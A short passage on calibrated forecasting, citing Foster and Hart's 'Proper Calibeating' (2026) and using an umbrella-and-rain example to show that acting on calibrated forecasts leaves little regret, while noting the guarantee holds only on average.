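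Believing a charlatan may also do less harm than believing an ordinary liar. Foster and Hart (*Proper Calibeating*, 2026) prove that people who act as if calibrated forecasts were correct end up with almost no regret. For example, someone who left their umbrella at home whenever the forecast gave a 30% chance of rain would have done little better by always taking it on those days. They may still have paid for expertise they didn't get, and a true expert might have told them which of those days would be wet. The guarantee is only an average over many days, so it offers no protection if the forecast is badly wrong on the day of a hurricane.
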